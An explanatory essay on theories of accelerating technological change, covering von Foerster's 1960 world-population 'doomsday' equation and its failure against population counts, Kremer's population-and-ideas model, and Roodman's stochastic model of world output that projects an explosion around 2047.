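# Accelerating technological change: what the models predict and whether it can be a field of study

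## What accelerating change means and how growth curves differ

Accelerating change is the claim that scientific and technological change gets faster over time. Historians, demographers, economists, physicists and futurists have made versions of it, usually based on a long series of numbers (world population, economic output, computations per dollar) or a list of turning points that get closer together towards the present. Some only describe the pattern, while others fit an equation to the series and extrapolate it to a specific date. The best-known example is a 1960 equation for world population, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

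This literature addresses two main questions. The first is whether acceleration has laws, meaning equations that describe the past speed-up and also hold for data their inventors had not seen. The second is whether the people who study acceleration share a subject. The futurist John Smart, founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, thinks they do and has proposed a science of accelerating change as one universal process. But a demographer counting people and an engineer plotting chip prices may have little in common beyond a curve that bends upwards. Growth that gets "faster and faster" can also follow several different curves, which lead to quite different futures.

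### Early statements

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He thought ocean steamers fit the same rule. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough.

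A fixed doubling time means a constant percentage rate, so the coal series by itself shows no rise in the growth rate. The rise comes from the earlier centuries, for which Adams had no figures. He assumed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, then suggested a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the last. Taken literally, that formula doubles the growth rate every hundred years, but Adams added that any other formula would do as well. He still called the law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", and predicted, wrongly, that any American still alive in 2000 would have mastered power without limit. In the same chapter he allowed that growth might end, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth".

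In 1947, the French philosopher François Meyer proposed a "loi d'accélération évolutive", a law of evolutionary acceleration. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes Meyer as perhaps the first to find such a law in both natural and human history. For human history, Meyer used four dates, each marking an upswing in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap is roughly two-fifths of the one before. This regular pattern rests on only three gaps between dates that Meyer picked. Roodman also dismisses Meyer's explanation, which borrows from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as pseudoscience.

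The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, and it includes no date, measured quantity or equation. Just before it, Ulam directly quotes a contrary worry of von Neumann's, that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosities might cease.

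### The equations

Exponential growth is the simplest case. If y is the quantity and t is time, then

dy/dt = sy

where dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time and s is the growth rate, a constant. At 3% a year the quantity doubles about every 23 years, whether it is large or small.

Hyperbolic growth changes one exponent:

dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate on the left and sy^B on the right. When B is zero, growth is exponential. When B is positive, the growth rate rises as y grows, and when B = 1, doubling y doubles its growth rate.

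The extra exponent in hyperbolic growth means that growth depends on contact between people. Exponential growth doesn't require contact: two towns that each grow at 3% still grow at 3% when a census adds them together. But under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, a population cut into two equal halves that never meet would grow at half its former rate. Roodman credits this observation to the three scientists behind the 1960 population equation, who were thinking of how people copy one another's innovations.

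Why should a positive B lead to an infinite value at a finite date? Gathering the y terms on one side and integrating gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

where y₀ is the starting value. The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at the date t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB). But y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. The doubling times give the same result in another form. With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and an endless series of such halvings adds up to a finite stretch of time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. This is a finite-time singularity.

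The size of B affects only how long it takes to reach the singularity. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power, however small, is enough to produce one. But in a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Roodman discusses, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, which is slower than any positive power. The solutions are double exponentials, which grow ever faster without reaching a singularity. Adams's formula of squares belongs to this family, so even an exact version of his law would not have set a final date.

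Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential at rate r. As y approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. The yearly gain is greatest when y is half of K, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

Johansen and Sornette show how the logistic equation can turn into the hyperbolic one. Tools, farming, fertilisers and vaccines raise K, the number of people the Earth can support. If K rises faster than in proportion to the population, the limiting term drops out and growth becomes hyperbolic. Much of the disagreement about where acceleration leads is about whether invention will keep raising K faster than growth uses up the added capacity.

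### Three curves that start alike

Take three quantities that all start at 1 and all grow at 3% a year to begin with. One is exponential, one is hyperbolic with B = 1, and one is logistic with a ceiling of 10. (For the logistic, r has to be 3.33%, because the bracket takes a tenth off at the start.)

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
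| 20 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 60 | 6.05 | no value | 4.51 |
| 100 | 20.1 | no value | 7.57 |

After ten years the highest figure is only about 6% above the lowest, a difference far too small to detect in estimates of ancient population. After thirty years the hyperbola is far above the others. Its first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3, the third 4.2, and all the doublings together take 33.3 years, after which the equation has no meaningful value.

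The exponential and logistic curves are still close at year 30, and they are the harder pair to tell apart in practice. If the ceiling is raised from 10 to 100 and initial growth stays at 3%, the logistic reaches 2.45 after thirty years instead of 2.32, a difference of about 5%. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites the view that no estimate of a ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint, which comes in year 66 when the ceiling is 10. It also warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

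Even perfect measurement might not help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) uses the spread of a new product as its example. The early figures come entirely from enthusiasts, while the turning point and the final total depend on later, more reluctant buyers. If the two groups behave differently, the early figures contain no information about the ceiling, and a logistic curve fitted to them gives only "spurious certainty". The hyperbola has a similar defect, since a fit with a positive B returns a date because the formula contains one, just as a logistic fit returns a ceiling.

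### What the graphs can show

On ordinary axes all three curves bend upwards at first, and a long series of world output looks nearly flat before rising steeply. The curves are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic vertical axis, which spaces 1, 10 and 100 equally. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical, while the logistic levels off towards its ceiling. Johansen and Sornette plotted two thousand years of world population this way and found a strong upward bend. This is good evidence that growth was faster than exponential over the period as a whole, but it doesn't establish that growth was hyperbolic, because a double exponential would also bend upwards.

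The hyperbola becomes a straight line only on a double-logarithmic plot, where the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the time remaining until the singularity. In the worked example, the quantity rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, as the time remaining falls tenfold, from 33.3 years to 3.3. On the same axes, the exponential flattens out near 2.7, its level at the date of the hyperbola's singularity. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, plots world output since 10,000 BCE this way. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Points 10 years, 1 year and a tenth of a year before the singularity are equally spaced on this axis, so the line can continue forever without reaching that date, while output rises without limit.

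Whoever draws the plot must first choose the final date. Roodman counts back from 2050 in the technical paper and from 2047 in the plain-language version, and reports a good straight line in both. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population. The later dates fitted the recent figures better and the early figures slightly worse, and all three captured the speed-up. When they considered letting a computer choose the date along with everything else, they found that many different solutions fitted almost equally well. A straight line on these axes is therefore much stronger evidence for the general shape of the curve than for any particular year.

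### What is supposed to be accelerating

When people talk about acceleration, they often confuse a rising level, a rising yearly gain and a rising growth rate. By Roodman's figures, output per person in the United States has grown at an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Each year tends to add more dollars than the last, but the growth rate has stayed roughly constant. The growth rate of world output, by contrast, has risen over ten thousand years. The earliest doublings probably took millennia, while the one that ended in 2019 began in 2000. In the worked example, someone living on the logistic curve would see larger gains every year until year 66 and could sincerely report that progress was speeding up, even though the percentage growth rate had been falling throughout.

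The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. Population is the easiest to measure. Roodman prefers economic output as a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate, but the two series are nearly identical for most of history. His output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so agreement between population and output that far back isn't independent evidence. Events such as Meyer's four upswings have no unit, and their spacing depends on who draws up the list. Research has units, but they measure effort more readily than results. Adams thought the number of minds pursuing force was the truest measure of its pull, and he saw that number grow from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905.

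Performance figures also depend heavily on definition, though they look firmer. Adams measured coal by the useful power it produced, and by his estimate each ton gave three to four times more power in 1900 than it had sixty years earlier. Without that gain, by his own numbers, the tonnage doubled only every fourteen or fifteen years. A change of scale can also affect whether growth appears to accelerate, because a quantity that grows exponentially rises by equal steps when one counts its doublings. Johansen and Sornette fitted their power law to the logarithm of world output rather than to output itself, which implies much more explosive growth than the same curve fitted to population.

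In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2007) compares many such measures. A trip round the world took Magellan's ships more than two years, a plane two weeks in 1945, and a supersonic plane less than a day. Messages went from about 0.03 bits per second by mounted courier to billions by optical fibre, and the real price of food fell by 75% in half a century. These measures improve at different rates, and one can stop improving while others continue. The last supersonic airliner retired in 2003, while data links kept getting faster. Treating them all as measures of a single rate of change requires a theory of what they have in common. Heylighen proposes that evolution is a learning process that keeps finding ways to do more with less.

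### Two meanings of singularity

A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, whereas the technological singularity is a forecast that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and transform the pace of change. Neither implies the other. The 1960 population equation reaches infinity although it does not include machines, and machines could surpass human intelligence while output grew at a steady 3% a year.

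Few people who fit hyperbolas expect the value to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. They treat the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as an early sign of that change, similar to the way friction rounds off a sharp transition in a physical system. That may be right, but it leaves a much weaker prediction. Instead of an explosion, the curve now predicts only that something will be different around the middle of the century, and growth, stagnation or collapse would all fit. Heylighen is more specific. He extrapolates a hyperbola to about 2040 and interprets that date as the point at which the web becomes a "global brain" for humanity. He gets the date from the curve, but the idea of a global brain comes from his theory of evolution.

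## World population and the equation that reached its date in November 2026

The equation that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026 appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote the paper with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and in the paper they took up a question typical of that field, how a population grows when its members can communicate.

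### How cooperation could speed up growth

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as in the logistic curve. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) accepts this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which can't communicate and so compete for resources. People can communicate and form coalitions, so the paper uses game theory to treat a well-connected humanity as a single player whose only opponent is nature. On this view, each additional person strengthens the coalition, so the growth rate per head should rise with population.

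To turn this into an equation, they let the growth rate a depend on a power of the population N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Integrating gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where a₀, k and K are constants and t₀ is the date they called doomsday. The exponent 1/k is the B of the general hyperbolic equation. The coalition argument supports a growth rate that rises with N, but it doesn't single out a power of N, and the authors introduced their formula with the word "tentatively". The logarithm in Lee's model would suit the argument just as well, and it sets no date.

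They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in calendar years. The typical miss was about 7%. The error margins were 14 billion either way on the 179 billion, 0.009 on the exponent and 5.5 years on the date. The 179 billion is the population that the equation gives one year before the end. Most of the crowding comes later still, since the formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before doomsday.

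The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke with no scientific support. Even the stated margin runs from May 2021 to May 2032, and it covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, not the possibility that the population would stop following the curve.

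The paper makes less cautious claims elsewhere. It notes that doomsday lay only 4% beyond the last data point, which is true of calendar years (69 against 1,958) but means little for a quantity that becomes infinite along the way. It also claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, but gives no calculation. Charlemagne would have had poor data. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find that world population stood near 200 million for more than five centuries in Roman times, and that steady growth resumed only around 500 CE.

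### What the authors expected

The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two thousand years. The authors wanted people to change that pattern of growth. In the closing pages, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population constant, and worked out what it would require. The population stays constant when the yearly birth rate equals one divided by the average life span. In 1960 that meant cutting births by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as other people's suggestions, without choosing among them.

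The paper's tone makes it hard to judge how serious von Foerster and his co-authors were. They ran the equation backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. They also regretted that people who emigrated to space could not get a permit to return. The press still took the forecast at face value, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations".

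Von Foerster's archived papers reveal only a little about what he and his co-authors intended. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that they had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then settled on "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never said in print that the prediction was an act. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* was about to publish, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. After defending the article, he never wrote about human population again. MacEachern doubts that the authors believed in the date, but doesn't think the archive settles what they did intend.

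The dispute revived shortly before the date. In "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (*Science*, 2026), the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the equation's early successes and eventual failure. Luis Rocha, a systems scientist who had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had overlooked the paper's tongue-in-cheek nature. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and to urge humanity to act before finite resources forced it to. Rocha also attributes to him the larger argument that past data can't predict a system that adapts.

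The 1960 paper clearly supports the call for action, but it fits the larger argument badly because it itself reasons from past data. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, because it had done so for over a hundred.

### Objections and early checks

*Science* printed several critical letters in 1961. According to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous", and its authors stood by their calculations. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues write that critics generally objected to the outlandish end point, the lack of a supporting model and the equation's suspicious simplicity.

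The complaint about the end point is strong because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until November 2026, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 4% in 2002 and 14% in 2020. Kenya's population grew by about 4% a year around 1980, one of the fastest natural increases recorded in any country. World population would therefore have had to fall below the curve soon after 2000, even if nobody had decided to have a smaller family.

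For a long time, population counts supported von Foerster's equation. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks in *Science*. The mathematician James Serrin published "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby, a cybernetician, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. World population was indeed ahead of the equation's prediction at that time.

### The forecast against the count

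The table compares the equation's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Actual relative to equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2% below |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 72% below |

The 1960 count comes from Gibbs, those for 1974 and 1987 from *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), and the 1994 figure from Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*. The 1987 and 1994 figures are United Nations estimates. The population predicted by the equation rose by two billion between January and July 2020. On the day the prediction reached infinity, the world had around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

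MacEachern estimates that the population fell behind the curve in about 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms has the population still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is small. The curve was gaining on the population by roughly 80 million people a year, so two estimates that differ by 100 million put the crossing more than a year apart.

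The population's growth rate fell below the equation's well before the totals crossed in the early 1990s. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% in the equation. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.2% in the equation. The faster growth in the first period had put the population above the curve, so it took nearly twenty years of growth below the equation's rate for the totals to cross. By then the equation's growth rate was almost 3% a year and the actual rate was about 1.5%.

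The claim that made the equation a law, that growth speeds up as population rises, had stopped being true by the mid-1970s. This weakens the usual summary that the equation worked until 1993, although it gave good totals for three decades and, according to bdnews24.com, beat most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 times the years remaining until November 2026, but its general formula gives 0.50. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960 and five in 2016, which match the printed figure. The general formula gives about 34 years and five and a half years.

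### Why more people might mean faster growth

Fowler (1983) found the same pattern in the data, reporting in *Binary Population Growth Processes* that the yearly increase depends on the square of the population, which is the hyperbola with B = 1. The curve doesn't explain why an extra person should raise everyone's growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

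Kremer combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population always grows to the limit of the food supply. When technology produces more food, people have more surviving children, until income per head falls back to subsistence. The larger population has more ideas, which lead to more food and further population growth.

The algebra is short. Let output be

Y = AN^α

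where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land each add less than the last. If income per head, Y/N, always returns to subsistence, then A must be proportional to N^(1−α), so each level of technology supports one size of population. Now let technology grow at a rate gN, in proportion to the number of possible inventors. The population must then grow at the rate gN/(1−α). This is proportional to N, so B is exactly 1, very close to the 1.01 that von Foerster's group had obtained by fitting.

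Kremer first tested the idea on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. On average, the growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in growth rates. The 1960 equation implies almost the same increase per billion people.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds. The growth rates come from the same estimates as the population sizes, and the earliest of those are little more than guesses. The fit also depends mostly on a few recent periods with very large populations and very fast growth. Anything else that rose over the same period, such as trade or the size of cities, would have passed the test too.

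Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found another problem using a larger set of estimates. They calculated that the growth rate held steady from about 5500 to 1700 BCE, and again from 1100 to 1680 CE, even though the population was increasing. Under Kremer's simple equation, the growth rate should have risen with the population. However, their evidence is weakened by how they prepared the data. They discarded outlying estimates and smoothed the rest until they could calculate growth rates from the series, so their 206 data points are far from 206 separate observations.

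Kremer's comparison of isolated landmasses is better evidence about cause and effect, because it starts from geography. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the inhabited world into pieces that had almost no contact until about 1500 CE. All of them began with similar technology, but the larger ones had room for more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger pieces should have pulled ahead and by 1500 should have supported more people per square kilometre. Kremer's figures are:

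| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The population densities fall in the predicted order, except that Tasmania's may have been higher than Australia's. The people of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out thousands of years after the sea cut them off. The figure for the Americas is based on an estimate of only 14 million inhabitants, but many historians prefer 50 million or more. A population of 50 million would raise the density to about 1.3, still well below the Old World's.

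Faster growth after 10,000 BCE can't have made Eurasia larger, so the comparison avoids the problem that growth might cause population size rather than the reverse. But it has only five cases, and they differ in more than size. Large landmasses tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which is Jared Diamond's explanation for much the same ranking, and most of Australia is dry. The comparison gives fair support to the view that larger connected populations advanced faster, but almost no support to the exact proportion between population and growth rate.

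### The demographic transition

Malthus's assumption failed first. In the demographic transition, a country moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. The death rate falls first, because better medicine, sanitation and food supply keep more children alive. Parents go on having as many children as before, so the population grows very fast. Later, often after a generation or more, parents have fewer children and growth slows.

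In 1960 much of the world was in the fast phase, which explains why the population ran ahead of the equation's curve. Later that decade, world population growth peaked at about 2% a year. Women then had about five children on average, and they now have a little over two. The number of people added each year peaked in the late 1980s at about 87 million. Gibbs reports Cohen as saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

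A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, raised that possibility in a letter to von Foerster within weeks of publication. She wrote that overpopulation would soon be under control if the law and doctors let women have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it. MacEachern found the woman's letter in his files, among the few that survive from the general public. It describes what happened better than the equation does, although family size depends on schooling, income and child survival as well as contraception.

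The birth rate has met the paper's target. It is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as MacEachern also notes in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). Yet the population is still growing. People live longer than they did in 1960, so by the paper's rule the birth rate that keeps the population constant has fallen. The large generations born during the boom have also been having children, which adds births even when families are small.

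Kremer included the demographic transition in a fuller version of the model. In this version, technology eventually raises output faster than the population can grow, because people can have children only so fast, and income per head starts to rise. Population growth increases with income when people are poor and falls with income once they are better off.

On this account, the transition broke only one link in the loop, the one from more food to more people. More people may still mean more ideas. We can't tell from population figures since 1970, which is one reason later writers turned to world output. Some of them expect growth to speed up again if AI can take the place of the missing researchers.

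### New fits to the old data

Physicists have returned to the curve in the last two years. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues plotted the reciprocal of the growth rate against time. For a hyperbola, this gives a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, so unlike the double-logarithmic plot, it doesn't require the analyst to choose a final date beforehand. They date the hyperbolic era from about 1680 to 1966, with some disturbances before 1790, and their line, when extended, reaches zero in 2026. The match with von Foerster's date is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because any such fit has to use much the same historical record as his.

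*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) also finds a hyperbola, which starts around 1700 and would reach infinity in 2030. Before 1700, according to the paper, the population grew exponentially for millennia, and its growth gradually became faster than exponential. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population and the added carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence about causes, since two quantities that both rise steeply will often rise in proportion. If both analyses are right about the dates, the hyperbola describes about three centuries of growth, not the two thousand years that von Foerster's group claimed.

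The two analyses disagree about what comes next. For the years after 1966, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues fit a curve in which the population rises as the 1.1 power of the years since 1919, which is close to adding the same number of people every year. Extended to 2100, the curve gives about 15 billion people and no peak. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a symmetrical peak in 2030. If the population followed that curve after the peak, it would return to its 1960 level by 2100. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

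Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, borrow an equation from the physics of glass:

dy/dt = (y/τ)exp(Ky)

Here y is the population, τ sets the timescale and K determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as numbers rise. Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth are all approximations to the equation. But the authors have to give K a new value for each period, 0.072 before about 1970 and −0.032 afterwards, and the equation does not predict when K will change again. The population becomes infinite as early as 2053 with the earlier value, and reaches 74 billion in 2260 with the later one, which they call unsustainable.

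Their paper drew attention for a third scenario, in which the population halves by 2064. They assume that a global crisis suddenly limits the Earth to 2 billion people. The world already has four times that many, so this assumption leads to a steep fall. Alessio Zaccone told IFLScience that he doesn't consider this scenario the most likely outcome (*Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064*).

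## World output since 10,000 BCE and the projected explosion around 2047

Although population growth has slowed, the world economy has kept growing at about 3.5% a year, because people in China and other once-poor countries grew richer. Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit a law of acceleration to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The fitted equation sends GWP to infinity in about 2047. Roodman wrote the paper in June 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. The paper's data stop in 2019, so later years provide a small out-of-sample test.

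### How to estimate the output of the ancient world

No government measured its country's output before modern times, so historians multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. Most of the income figures derive from the work of the British economic historian Angus Maddison, who gave world averages for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. Until about 1800, most people lived only a little above Maddison's subsistence level of $400 a year (in 1990 prices), so estimates of early GWP mainly reflect population.

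The American economist Brad De Long extended the series back to one million BCE in 1998. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied that slope to estimates of ancient population growth to estimate incomes. Roodman doubts that the slope holds so far back, because it comes from the period when the world was escaping Malthus's trap. Maddison's later estimates also contradict De Long's results. They show average income falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000 and then rising to $566 by 1500, whereas De Long's method puts most of the rise in the first thousand years.

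In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts finds that the growth rate in De Long's series rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because De Long calculated the early incomes from population growth.

For his own series, Roodman takes population figures before 1500 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He sets income at subsistence in 10,000 BCE, uses Maddison's figures from 1 CE, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose whenever population did.

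| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

Output in this series grows about 250-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700 CE, while population grows 150-fold and income per person only 65%. A curve fitted to GWP before 1700 is therefore mostly fitted to population estimates, largely the same ones Kremer used, and their errors carry over to it. Filling the gaps by rule also hides real events. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

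Agreement between population estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later authors have mostly copied or adjusted earlier ones. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's candid assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." To measure the uncertainty, he uses HYDE, a database of past population and land use, which gives margins of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The fit gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

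### Adding random shocks to the growth equation

Roodman starts from the hyperbolic equation, in which the growth rate rises as a power B of the level, and adds two terms. Informally,

growth rate = sY^B + δ + shock

where Y is GWP. The term sY^B stands for the output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. The constant δ is negative if tools wear out and skills disappear faster than anything replaces them for free. The shock stands for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The full version is

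dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a tiny random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps.

Shocks matter more under this equation than they would under exponential growth. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so the damage compounds for centuries. The gains from an early invention compound in the same way. Kremer's regressions attached a separate error to each growth rate and did not account for its effect on later growth. They also treated an error over ten years as if it had the same form as one over five, which can't be right if the first five years alter the next five. In Roodman's model, shocks act at every instant, so a single equation gives the odds of different outcomes over a gap of any length. This matters because the first two observations in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two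 are nine.

Roodman says he chose the square root for convenience. It allows a change of variable to X = Y^(−B), which falls in a straight line to zero under hyperbolic growth without shocks. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls, and GWP explodes if X reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller solved the equation that governs X in 1951, and economists have since used it to model interest rates.

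Feller's solution gives an exact formula for how likely each observation is, given the one before it. Roodman chooses the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series as likely as possible. If the likelihood falls steeply as B moves away from its best value, the estimate of B is precise and its standard error is small. Earlier curve fits to long-run output didn't model chance in this way, so there was no way to tell how precise their exponents were. In simulated histories where the true B was known, Roodman's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. However, the simulations used Roodman's own equation, so they show only that the method works if the equation is true.

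With this simplification, the same B determines both the trend and the size of the shocks. If history was more or less erratic than that link implies, the model will give the wrong range of possible outcomes.

### The estimates and the forecast

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Exponential growth would require B to be zero, which is eleven standard errors below the estimate. For 10,000 BCE, the fitted equation gives growth of about 0.016% a year, a doubling time of more than 4,000 years. At 2019's level of output, it gives about 7% a year, twice the actual rate.

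Starting from 2019, half of the model's possible futures explode by 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. In the model, the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69, because the shocks are far too small to hold back an economy this large. The standard error of that probability is almost fifty times the estimate, and neither number accounts for the chance that the equation is wrong, which is far greater than one in 10^69.

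The date depends on which data go in.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. The yearly figures contain booms and slumps that cancel out within a few years, which can make growth look less explosive than it is. The older data reach back before language, which may have changed how ideas spread. When the model is fitted to data from one million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950, an economy starting in one million BCE has a 98% chance of never exploding, and only one of 99 simulated histories explodes. Under the preferred fit, an economy starting in 10,000 BCE is almost certain to explode. The model's estimate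 of how lucky humanity has been therefore changes with the data used.

In Roodman's trials, a consistent bias in the ancient figures shifted the projected explosion by only a few years. Cutting output in 10,000 BCE by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later dates, moved it to 2050. Raising the early figures nearly threefold moved it to 2043. The trials did not cover errors that vary from one date to the next, which could create or hide a speed-up.

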